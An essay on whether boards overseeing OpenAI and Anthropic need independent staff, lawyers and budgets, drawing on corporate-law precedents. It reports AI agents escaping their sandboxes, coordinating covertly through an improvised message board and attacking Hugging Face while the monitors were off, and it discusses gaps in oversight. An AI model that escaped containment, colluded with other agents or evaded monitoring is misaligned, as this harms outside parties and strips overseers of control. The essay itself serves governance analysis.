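# Independent staff, counsel and budgets for boards overseeing AI companies

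## How part-time directors learn what an AI company is doing

A board of directors is responsible for a company but doesn't run it. Its members choose the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and can dismiss the people who carry them out, and most of them hold other jobs. At the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, some directors also have a legal duty to a public mission, either as their only duty or alongside their duty to investors. These mission directors, a term that includes trustees here, learn most of what they know from the chief executive and other full-time officers, whose work they have to judge. Some mission directors can stop the release of a new AI model. People disagree about whether giving them their own staff, lawyers and money would help them use such powers well.

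In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them, as Anthropic explained when it announced its structure in 2023. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. But under the PBC form alone, only stockholders can vote a director out. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs, and each has placed another body above its board.

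### Who sits above the two companies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it restructured, and a public benefit corporation (PBC) now runs the business while the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, oversees it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who police charities in their states, did not oppose the change, and in return OpenAI made a set of commitments (the State agreements). Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the Delaware terms. Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors. Either the Foundation or a two-thirds vote of the investors can remove them, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded the week after the restructuring. On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission.

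The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. In November 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, the SSC consisted of four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff: the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs it, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. In September 2026 the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, he and Kolter are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the PBC's board.

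Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It has seats for five trustees, who Anthropic (2026) says hold no equity in the company. The Trust owns a special class of stock that pays nothing and whose one important right is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) works out from the company's charter that this majority was four of seven seats, one of them vacant, before the company went public in November 2026. The co-founders dominate the election of the other directors because they hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

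Accounts differ on what the Trust can block directly. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the Trust's designers, describes a right to advance notice of certain key board actions, which is not a right to veto them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes one such case. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the company's Risk Report if Anthropic wants to proceed mainly on the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' AI already poses. Otherwise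 the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy make the final determination. The Trust can always replace directors, but that is a slow way to resolve a dispute over one release.

### From a test log to a board paper

The overseers can use all these powers only if somebody tells them there is something to stop. For example, two weeks before a release, an engineer might find that in 3 of 400 test runs the new model, working as an agent, reached a computer outside its sealed environment.

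Even honest staff can tell directors only about problems they have noticed. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reports that OpenAI faced scrutiny in 2026 over a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their restraints and broke into outside computer systems without the company's researchers knowing.

Suppose the engineer does notice, and tells a team leader. The team leader reasonably wonders whether the test equipment was at fault and asks for a second run. A week later, the result goes into a written risk assessment that covers dozens of other tests, and whoever edits it changes "3 of 400, cause unknown" to "rare, under investigation". The new phrase is accurate, but it no longer prompts anyone to ask, as the engineer would have, what the model did once it got out.

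The assessment then goes to the executives. At Anthropic, two officers judge whether the risk assessment is adequate, and one of them, the chief executive, also answers for revenue. In the meeting Sharma sketches, the safety team wants more testing, sales wants the release, and the finance chief foresees a revenue shortfall for the quarter. The executives may sincerely decide that a software patch settles the matter and close the item. Closed items tend to be left out of board papers, because management drafts those papers and a board meeting has room for only a few subjects. If the item is still due to go to the board but misses the papers for a quarterly meeting by a day, it waits three months, and by then customers have been using the model for ten weeks or more.

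Nobody in this chain has lied, so a rule against misleading the board would not have helped.

The State agreements do address part of the problem. The SSC's chair may observe every meeting of the PBC's board, receives everything that the PBC's directors regularly receive, and also gets any additional safety information that goes to them. So management cannot brief the PBC's board and leave the chair in the dark. But this particular right is tied to what the PBC's directors get. If the three test runs dropped out at the team leader's desk, the PBC's directors never heard of them and the chair has nothing to share in. (The agreements separately promise the Foundation access to the PBC's employees.)

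An engineer could also go straight to the overseers. Three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the SSC in the second half of 2026, but only after OpenAI had dismissed them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the committee that the way the company handled and explained the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are parties to the dispute and acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. Still, their letter illustrates a weakness of any informal channel, which works only while employees believe it is safe to use.

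Directors who distrust their main source of information are in an even worse position. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the dynamics behind these events are still contested three years later, although an independent review found a breakdown in trust.

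### Whose lawyer the general counsel is

A large company's general counsel, its chief in-house lawyer, usually attends board meetings and often helps prepare the papers, so a worried director might turn to them. But under Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct, which most US states follow in some form, a company's lawyer represents the organisation, which acts through the people authorised to speak for it. Day to day, those people are management. The chief executive typically hires the general counsel, sets their work and has a large say over their pay.

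The same rule does give lawyers a way to bypass management. A lawyer who knows that an officer is breaking the law, or violating a legal duty to the company, in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury must ordinarily report it to someone more senior, and to the board if necessary. But this duty covers only legal violations. The official comment on the rule places decisions about policy and operations, including ones that carry serious risk, outside the lawyer's role. Releasing a model after thin testing may well break no law, and in that case the rule does not require the general counsel to tell the directors.

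OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a separate corporation from the public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the business. If the SSC wants to know whether it may halt a release over the PBC's objections, the PBC's general counsel already represents the other side. A lawyer who served both corporations would have two clients in disagreement. Anthropic's trustees are even further removed from the company's lawyers, because the Trust is a stockholder and a company's lawyer does not represent its stockholders.

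### The arithmetic of hours

Time limits what directors can do even with perfect access. In the years before the pandemic, surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors, the American directors' association, put the average at roughly 250 hours a year for a seat on a listed company's board. A committee of four at that rate has

4 × 250 = 1,000 hours a year.

A full-time employee working 40 hours a week for 48 weeks supplies 1,920 hours, so the four directors together amount to about half of one post. A fifth member brings the total to 1,250 hours, or 65% of a post. In October 2026, the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consisted of the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. At the average rate of 250 hours each, they would supply 500 hours, about a quarter of a post.

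Even these totals overstate how much safety work the committees can do. The survey figure covers everything a director does, including accounts, executive pay and strategy. If a quarter of the time went to safety, the committee of four would have 250 hours for it, or about six working weeks of one person. Directors' hours also don't add up the way employees' hours do, because four members who each spend an hour reading the same paper use four of the committee's hours on it.

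There are two fair objections to this calculation. Members of the SSC may work far longer than the average director, particularly after the incidents of 2026. A director's task is also to judge rather than inspect, and one good question from someone who knows the field may achieve as much as weeks of reading by a junior employee. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) offers the SSC this kind of expertise. But for four directors to match a single full-time employee, each would have to spend 480 hours a year, or ten hours a week, on safety alone. Few people with another full-time job could keep that up. Anthropic's trustees have such jobs too, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists among them the heads of a global health organisation and a national security think tank.

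### Staff, counsel and budget

Directors already have a right to ask questions, but they must first suspect something, and the answers usually come from the people whose conduct is in doubt. Staff, counsel and a budget each help with a different part of this problem.

Standing staff are permanent employees whom only the board or its committee can hire, direct or dismiss. They are useful because they are present between meetings. In the invented case above, a staff member could read the test log, ask the engineer about the 3 runs, and check a month later whether the patch still worked, even if no director knew the log existed.

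Independent counsel means lawyers whom the directors choose and whose client is the board or committee. They can advise the directors confidentially on the extent of their powers, question employees formally, and draft an order to halt a release so that the order withstands a challenge. They will be no better than the directors at reading a test log. Delaware's attorney general had similar advisers when she reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. Her office, the Delaware Department of Justice, says it retained independent counsel and an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal.

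An independent budget is money that directors can spend without management's approval. It lets them pay an outside laboratory to repeat a test, replace an adviser they no longer trust, or continue an inquiry after management has declared it closed. If management must approve each invoice, it can end the work of staff and counsel by declining to pay. Sharma urges boards to "fund the pause" by working out beforehand how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay. The directors' budget is separate from these company costs and pays for finding out whether to stop.

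There are four main views on what mission directors need. Some people want standing staff, arguing that only people who are there every day will notice what nobody reports. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who fought OpenAI's original restructuring plan, told 80,000 Hours that leaving the SSC's work to four volunteer directors would be "a big failure mode". Others would have directors hire outside lawyers and experts when a problem arises, which would give them independent expertise without a permanent office. A third group favours a support agreement, a contract that obliges the company to give its overseers information, people or other resources, because most of the relevant knowledge and equipment is already inside the company. Sceptics of all three remedies argue that loyalty and power come first, because directors who side with management, or who would lose a fight with it, will not act on what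 they learn.

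## The case for permanent staff who answer to the board

In October 1972 Arthur Goldberg, a former US Supreme Court justice, resigned from the board of Trans World Airlines (TWA). He had proposed that the outside directors, who held no job at the airline, form their own committee, hire experts and report to the full board. The board turned him down. Goldberg gave his reasons in the *New York Times*, arguing that outside directors saw the company only through management's presentations and could not supervise it as corporate law assumed they did. He wrote that they mostly made management's decisions look legitimate.

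Supporters of permanent staff for mission directors also argue that someone who works on the subject every week will remember what management promised. If management promises a fix in March and everyone has stopped mentioning it by June, that person will notice.

### The board suite and Board 3.0

The law professors Kobi Kastiel and Yaron Nili revived Goldberg's complaint in *"Captured Boards"* (2017). They argued that directors with no financial ties to the chief executive can still depend on the chief executive for nearly everything they know about the company, a problem they called informational capture. They compared ordinary independent directors with those whom activist hedge funds put on boards. A hedge fund's nominee can draw on the fund's analysts, who may have studied the company for months, and can check management's figures against theirs.

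Kastiel and Nili wanted other independent directors to have similar help from a "board suite", a support staff inside the company that would answer to those directors. The staff would gather information from around the business, test management's analysis and prepare the directors for meetings.

Two other law professors, Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon, went further in *Board 3.0* (2019). They described the directors of a typical listed company as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". They based their proposal on companies owned by private equity firms, where the firm's people sit on the board and have its analysts to support them. A listed company would add a few directors of this kind, who would form a strategic review committee. An office of analysts would help them judge whether management's strategy was working. Gilson and Gordon offered this as an option and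 did not want the law to require it.

Both proposals were meant to protect stockholders from weak management, so they need some changes to suit an AI company with a public mission. The analysts would study test results and security failures instead of profit margins, which is easy enough to arrange. Pay is harder to adapt, because Gilson and Gordon wanted to motivate their new directors with long-term stock, whereas Anthropic's trustees hold no equity so that the share price will not sway them. Mission directors could have an office of analysts like the one in Board 3.0, but they would need to be motivated by something other than stock.

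The evidence for either proposal is also mostly by analogy. Private equity directors are well informed, but they represent an owner who can replace the chief executive, so it is difficult to tell how much of their success comes from their analysts and how much from that power.

### The rule for mutual funds

American law comes closest to giving directors their own staff in its rules for mutual funds. A mutual fund has a board but usually no employees. An outside firm, the adviser, typically sets up the fund, manages its money and charges it a fee. The fund's directors have to judge the adviser's work using information that comes mostly from the adviser. The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position.

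In 2003 investigators found that several advisers had let favoured clients trade at the expense of a fund's other investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded in 2004 with five new conditions for funds that wanted to rely on certain common exemptions from investment law:

- Independent directors must make up at least three-quarters of the board.
- An independent director must chair it.
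- The board must assess its own performance every year.
- The independent directors must meet at least quarterly without the others.
- The independent directors must have authority to hire employees, and to retain the advisers and experts they need.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued the SEC over the three-quarters requirement and the independent chair. In June 2005 a federal appeals court held that the SEC had not properly considered what these two conditions would cost. The SEC adopted them again eight days later. In April 2006 the court struck them down because the SEC had relied on cost information without giving the public a chance to comment on it. The Chamber had not challenged the other three conditions and they survived, so independent fund directors still have authority to hire their own employees.

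The SEC allowed fund boards to hire their own staff but did not require it. The rule sets no minimum number of staff and no budget, so a board can comply without hiring anyone. Few boards seem to have built an office of any size, but some did. For many years the trustees of the Putnam mutual funds, a large group, told investors that they had an administrative staff, auditors and lawyers who were independent of Putnam's management firm.

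### What critics asked of OpenAI

Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers, campaigners and former OpenAI staff, had fought OpenAI's original restructuring plan. Within days of the restructuring, the coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) named five signs by which the public could judge whether the new structure was working. One was whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) received significant resources, "including full-time staff and consulting experts". The coalition thought it unrealistic to expect part-time directors alone to oversee a company with thousands of employees in such a fast-moving field.

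Tyler Whitmer, who signed that statement, told 80,000 Hours that he wanted staff whose whole job would be to support the SSC and who would report to it. He also wanted the Foundation to hire a manager for this work. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, suggested that the Foundation might need two chief executives, one for its grants and one to lead the research behind the SSC's decisions.

The OpenAI Foundation has since hired staff, but to work on its grants. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). They included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, to lead its programme on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on life sciences. In August the Foundation announced that it was recruiting for more than 20 roles. The roles it named were a head of AI for Alzheimer's disease, a head of grant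 operations, a head of talent and chiefs of staff for two of the grant programmes. As of September, Not For Private Gain knew of no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation worked on overseeing the public benefit corporation (PBC). The Foundation also had no chief executive.

The list of vacancies looked much the same in late November, when the OpenAI Foundation was advertising 14 posts, nine in its grant programmes and five in general administration. The post whose title came closest to the SSC's work, programme officer for AI model safety, belonged to the AI resilience programme. One job description in the OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* involves dealing with the PBC as a supplier. Whoever gets that job will "build and manage the partnership" through which the Foundation obtains models and computing power, so they will need the PBC's goodwill and would be badly placed to investigate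 it.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had lost sight of the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. That may read too much into one answer, because the question was about research, which the coalition agrees is not the nonprofit's job. Still, Taylor did not mention anyone who checks the PBC's safety work for the SSC, although he could easily have done so.

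When Paul Christiano joined the SSC, Taylor said in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that Christiano would strengthen the committee's work. He probably will, but he is another part-time member with no known staff.

The PBC's first annual report on its mission could settle the question. The State agreements require such a report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include figures in it for the SSC's money, people and access to technology, so that outsiders could compare them from year to year. As of early December, neither a report with those figures nor a hire for the SSC was publicly known. OpenAI may have lent the committee some of the PBC's employees without announcing it, but they would still have their careers at the PBC to consider.

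### Eight weeks in the summer of 2026

In OpenAI's most serious incident, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident best illustrates what permanent staff might do. Not For Private Gain pieced together the chronology from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports.

From 12 May, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an improvised internal message board. A team at the company noticed this that month but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, the people responding to suspicious activity traced it to a test of the models' hacking abilities and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents then attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.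 Its automated monitors, which read the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, had not been running on these tests.

The first messages came only eight weeks before the decision to resume, so all of this could have happened between two quarterly board meetings. A standing office would have had several chances to intervene. Its staff might not have understood the message board any better than OpenAI's engineers did, but the decisions of 27 June and 7 July were easier to question, because both times people who knew something was wrong chose to carry on. An investigator who was told of such decisions the same day could have called the SSC's chair. A routine check of which tests had working monitors could have found the gap before the attack.

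An office might not have prevented the break-in. The public doesn't know what the SSC had heard by then, and a well-informed committee might have made the same choices. The SSC has also used its power without any known staff, twice formally asking for models to be delayed.

OpenAI has its own safety teams, but management can reorganise them, which is one reason a board committee needs separate staff. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that in July 2026, the month of the attack, OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, a committee that relies on the company's safety teams can lose its best source in a reorganisation it had no part in.

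### An office for the SSC

Neither Whitmer nor the coalition has drawn up the office in detail. A workable version for the SSC could begin with six people.

| Post | Number | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Head of office | 1 | Briefs the SSC and observes the meetings at which executives decide on releases |
| Technical investigators | 3 | Read test logs and incident reports, and repeat selected tests |
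| Security engineer | 1 | Checks that test environments and monitors work as the company describes |
| Lawyer | 1 | Advises on the SSC's powers, sits in on difficult interviews and brings in outside counsel |

Working full time, they would work a combined 11,520 hours a year, about nine times the estimate for the SSC's five members. The Foundation already pays for people of roughly this seniority. OpenAI Foundation's *Chief of Staff, AI Resilience* offers $244,000 to $336,000 a year.

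The head of the office should report to the SSC's chair, who is not allowed to serve on the PBC's board. If the head reported to the full Foundation board, most of the people receiving the reports would also sit on the board of the business under review. The Foundation should employ the staff and pay them from its own funds, and they should hold no PBC stock or options.

The staff would need to read the company's records directly, without asking an executive to select them. These include raw test results, incident tickets, monitoring records and successive drafts of risk assessments. The drafts would show edits such as a change from "cause unknown" to "under investigation". Staff should also be able to run their own tests on an unreleased model. They don't need to be able to alter anything, and the company can log what they open. Because these records are valuable to thieves and competitors,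 the staff should work on OpenAI's premises and under its security rules.

In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, disputes, and cooling-off periods. The SSC's office could start with the same topics. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, and that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. The SSC should therefore have its staff's access written into an agreement that management cannot narrow on its own.

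The staff also need to interview people, because they cannot learn from records why an engineer ran a test twice. They should be able to speak to any employee without a manager present. The company should tell all employees in advance, in writing, that answering the office's questions is part of their job and that it will not punish them for it. If a manager refuses an interview or a document, the SSC should hear of it within a day or two. The office can promise not to tell managers who spoke to it, but it cannot promise complete secrecy, because a court might later order it to hand over its notes.

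Employees have reason to want the protection in writing. In their letter to the SSC, Korbak and colleagues wrote that one of them, Mikita Balesni, had been talking to OpenAI directors and senior executives about his work on agreements between AI companies, and believed he had their support. OpenAI dismissed him anyway. The company may see the matter differently, but an employee who reads the letter could easily conclude that talking to a director won't protect them.

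The office's own staff also need protection from dismissal, and mutual funds again offer a model. A 2003 SEC rule requires every fund to have a chief compliance officer whom only the fund's board can remove, with the agreement of most of its independent directors. The same directors must approve the officer's pay and meet privately with the officer at least once a year. The rule also forbids the adviser's people from coercing or misleading the officer. It applies even to the many compliance officers who work for the adviser.

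If a simple majority of the SSC could remove the head of the office, the head would have weak protection at OpenAI. Three of the SSC's five members appear to sit on the PBC's board too, and they could outvote the other two. Removal should therefore require the agreement of both members who serve only the Foundation, currently Zico Kolter and Christiano. A fixed term of perhaps five years would also help. A ban on working for the PBC for two years after leaving the office would help too, since an investigator who hopes to be hired there may be lenient with the company.

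Legal protections can still fail. US inspectors general investigate federal agencies from within, and the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing one. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without that notice. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful, but declined to reinstate the inspectors. An office for the SSC would be safer than the inspectors general were if the PBC's chief executive had no say in employing its staff.

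### The danger of a second management

Executives have good reason to worry that such an office could become a second management without anyone intending it. For example, the office might ask a team for a weekly report, and the team assigns an engineer to write it. An investigator then suggests a change to a test. Before long, the engineers are showing the office their plans in advance to avoid trouble later. Two groups now approve each test, and neither is fully responsible for it. If something goes wrong, management can say that the committee's own staff saw the plan and didn't object.

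Clearly limiting the staff's authority would prevent much of this. They could read documents, ask questions, repeat tests and report to the SSC, but not approve plans or give employees instructions. The rules would state that the staff's silence never counts as consent. Only the SSC could require a change or halt a release, by a recorded vote. If the staff had not finished their work by the release date, the release would go ahead unless the SSC voted to stop it. This default carries some risk if the model is dangerous, so the chair could be allowed to impose a single 72-hour pause while the committee meets.

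Even so, a question from the committee's staff will never feel ordinary to employees. Some engineers will treat it as an order, and some managers will drop a risky idea rather than defend it. Supporters of the office may regard this as a benefit, while an executive trying to keep up with a competitor will see it as a drawback, and both can be right.

Directors could also come to depend on their staff as heavily as they once depended on management. If the office reads 500 incident reports and passes on ten, its head decides which incidents the SSC considers. Members could guard against this by reading a few randomly chosen reports each month from those the office did not pass on. They should also hear management's answer to each serious finding before acting on it, because investigators make mistakes, and the engineers who built the system are often the first to notice them.

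## The case for outside lawyers and experts hired when needed

Hiring outsiders when a problem comes up appeals to people who worry that a permanent office would turn into a second management, because a law firm that spends three months on one question and then leaves can hardly do that. The directors choose the lawyers and experts, the company pays, and the work ends with a report. For more than twenty years, American law has given the right to hire advisers at company expense to audit committees, the groups of independent directors who oversee listed companies' accounts and outside auditors. Supporters think that mission directors need much the same right and no standing staff.

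### Enron and WorldCom

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president of the energy trader Enron, warned its chairman that the company's accounting could bring it down. Management gave the matter to Vinson & Elkins, Enron's regular law firm, which had worked on some of the deals she complained about. The firm agreed at the outset not to second-guess the accounting advice of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. In mid-October, seven weeks before Enron went bankrupt, the firm concluded that the facts did not justify a wider independent investigation.

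By then the board had started its own inquiry. William Powers, the dean of a law school, joined the board to lead the inquiry, and his committee hired a different law firm and different accountants. The committee reported in February 2002 that the chief financial officer had made at least $30 million from partnerships that did business with Enron. Powers had an easier task than Vinson & Elkins because Enron's accounting problems were already becoming public, but Vinson & Elkins had also agreed not to examine what Watkins was worried about.

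The telephone company WorldCom collapsed a few months later. Cynthia Cooper, its head of internal audit, found that the company had recorded everyday costs as investments, which inflated its profits. When the chief financial officer asked her to postpone her work, she went to the chair of the audit committee. In June 2002 WorldCom admitted to misstatements of $3.8 billion. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the next month.

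### Section 301 and Rule 10A-3

Section 301 of the Act works through the stock exchanges. Rule 10A-3, which the SEC adopted in 2003, bars an exchange from listing a company unless its audit committee has certain powers. A company that falls short can fix the problem before it loses its listing. Three clauses of the current text, in the eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, matter most here.

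The clause on advisers allows the committee to hire its own lawyers and other experts whenever it decides that its work requires them, so management has no say in whether the committee needs a lawyer. The committee may still use the company's lawyers. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), which explains the rule, adds in a footnote that no committee has to retain independent counsel.

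The funding clause requires the company to provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee", for the auditor, the advisers and the committee's ordinary administrative expenses. Congress had listed only the auditor and the advisers (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*), and the SEC added the administrative expenses. The rule sets no maximum. The SEC reasoned that a committee would be less effective if it depended on management's discretion to pay the people it hired.

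The complaints clause requires a procedure for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including a confidential and anonymous way for employees to submit them. The SEC acknowledged that audit committees depend partly on management for information and that managers may lack the incentive to report their own questionable practices. It let each committee design its own procedure.

To keep the committee independent, the rule also requires every member to be a director of the listed company and bars members from taking consulting or advisory fees from it. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, so that the auditor doesn't see management as its employer. Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

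Congress extended the idea to executive pay in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 952 lets a listed company's compensation committee hire its own pay consultants and lawyers at the company's expense. Before choosing one, the committee must consider six possible sources of bias under the SEC's rule:

- other work that the adviser's firm does for the company
- the share of the firm's revenue that comes from the company
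- the firm's own policies on conflicts of interest
- the adviser's ties to members of the committee
- the adviser's holdings of the company's stock
- the adviser's or the firm's ties to the company's executives

Having considered all this, the committee may still hire an adviser with conflicts. Researchers have since disputed how much such conflicts matter.

### How a committee investigates

Suppose the engineer in the invented case sends an anonymous message to the directors' safety committee about the 3 test runs in which a model reached an outside computer. The chair reads it and decides that it deserves an investigation. (In other cases the trigger is a letter from a regulator, or a warning from the auditor, who must tell the audit committee about likely illegal acts.)

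The committee's first decision is which law firm to hire. It should ask each firm how much it has earned from the company in recent years and whether it hopes to earn more. The engagement letter should name the committee as the client and state that only the committee can end the work, even though the company pays the bills.

Next the committee sets the scope in a written resolution. In this case the committee might ask what the model did in the 3 runs, who knew, who changed "cause unknown" to "under investigation", and whether the company had left other incidents out of its risk assessments. A narrow scope keeps the work quick and cheap, but Vinson & Elkins accepted a limit at Enron that made its conclusion nearly worthless. The lawyers should therefore be free to ask for a wider scope.

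On the same day, the lawyers tell the company to stop deleting records automatically and to copy the relevant messages and files, if possible before the people involved hear of the investigation. An AI company also has unusual things to preserve, such as its agents' logs, the test environment and the exact version of the model. In July 2026 OpenAI rebuilt an internal service that its agents had crashed. According to Not For Private Gain, this wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate. OpenAI did not intend to destroy evidence, but repairs like this can do so by accident, so an investigator has to give the order to preserve it early.

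The interviews usually begin with junior staff and work upwards. The lawyers must tell each employee that they represent the committee, not the employee, and that the committee may pass on what it hears. A company can discipline employees who refuse to answer, but the committee has no power to summon anyone outside the company, so an engineer who has left can decline.

Legal privilege covers much of what outside lawyers learn. It protects confidential communications between lawyer and client made to get or give legal advice, and the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that it can extend to interviews a company's lawyers conduct with ordinary employees. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a court could order the company to produce a test log, though probably not a lawyer's memo about it. If a board committee needs a laboratory to repeat a test, its lawyers often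 hire the laboratory, because privilege may then cover the laboratory's work too.

Privilege lets directors speak frankly, but sharing a report with a regulator can waive it, so committees are often reluctant to publish. OpenAI, for instance, released only a summary of the outside review that followed the events of November 2023. This is a drawback for directors with a duty to the public, because the public may never learn what the lawyers found.

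In Delaware, a corporation normally can't use privilege to withhold its legal advice from its own directors. The Court of Chancery, the state's business court, explained in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) that a board can withhold advice from a director by openly forming a committee with its own counsel. OpenAI's SSC would be wise to settle who can see its counsel's advice before any dispute, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board.

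At the end, the lawyers report orally or in writing, and the committee decides what to do. The Powers committee took about three months. In the invented case the release was two weeks away, so the directors would have to delay it or decide on partial findings. They could save some time by keeping a firm on retainer and agreeing on security arrangements with a few outside experts in advance, so that they could spend the first day preserving evidence instead of negotiating fees.

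### Why the choice of adviser matters

Delaware courts have looked closely at how committees find their advisers, mostly in cases where a dominant stockholder was on the other side of a deal.

*Kahn v. Tremont* (1997) concerned the businessman Harold Simmons, who controlled a company called Valhi and had effective control of another, Tremont. Tremont paid Valhi more than $90 million for a block of shares. Three of Tremont's outside directors formed a committee to negotiate the price. Tremont's general counsel recommended the committee's lawyer, who had previously done work connected with Simmons's companies. The committee's financial adviser had links to a bank that had earned substantial fees from those companies. One of the three directors, a former paid consultant to Simmons's businesses, did most of the committee's work.

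The Delaware Supreme Court decided that the committee had not operated independently, so the defendants had to prove that the deal was fair. A properly independent committee would have shifted that burden to the stockholders who sued. The court counted the lawyer's and banker's connections against the committee, along with the conduct of its members, without finding that either adviser had given bad advice.

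The committee in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014) fared much better. The financier Ronald Perelman's holding company owned 43% of M&F Worldwide and offered to buy the rest. It promised from the start to drop the offer unless both an independent committee and a majority of the other stockholders approved. The committee hired its own lawyers and bankers and negotiated the price up from $24 a share to $25. The court applied its most lenient standard of review, under which judges rarely overturn a decision. One condition for using that standard was that the committee could freely choose its advisers and definitively reject the deal.

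The reasoning in these cases still applies to an AI company, although neither case was about safety and Delaware's legislature relaxed the rules for most such deals in 2025. Suppose the chief executive's general counsel offers the SSC a list of three excellent law firms. All three may depend on the general counsel for future work, so the SSC would do better to find its own firm. The M&F Worldwide decision also pairs free choice of advisers with the power to refuse a deal, since a committee that can only recommend gains much less from good advice.

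### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Its audit committee now has all the rights in Rule 10A-3. Newly listed companies may take up to a year to make every member of the committee independent, but the rule doesn't allow that delay for the committee's rights to advisers and funding.

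The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of Nasdaq's requirements. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, as KSL reported. Rule 10A-3 has no exemption for controlled companies, but the Dodd-Frank rule does, so Anthropic's compensation committee is entitled only to the advisers that the board or its charter allows.

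The audit committee's right to advisers extends only as far as its duties, which centre on accounts, financial reporting and audits. If Anthropic's agents broke into another company's systems, the committee could reasonably investigate whether Anthropic faced large claims or had misled its investors. Hiring a laboratory to find out whether a new model was safe to release would stretch the rule. That question belongs to the board's safety and risk committee, which has no statutory right to advisers. The board can write the same right into that committee's charter, but it could later remove it.

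Rule 10A-3 doesn't cover the trustees, because they are not directors. The 2023 account by the Trust's designers, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a power to request resources from Anthropic, which may refuse on certain grounds, but no separate power to hire advisers. Trustees can generally pay lawyers out of a trust's property, but this Trust's stock pays it no income.

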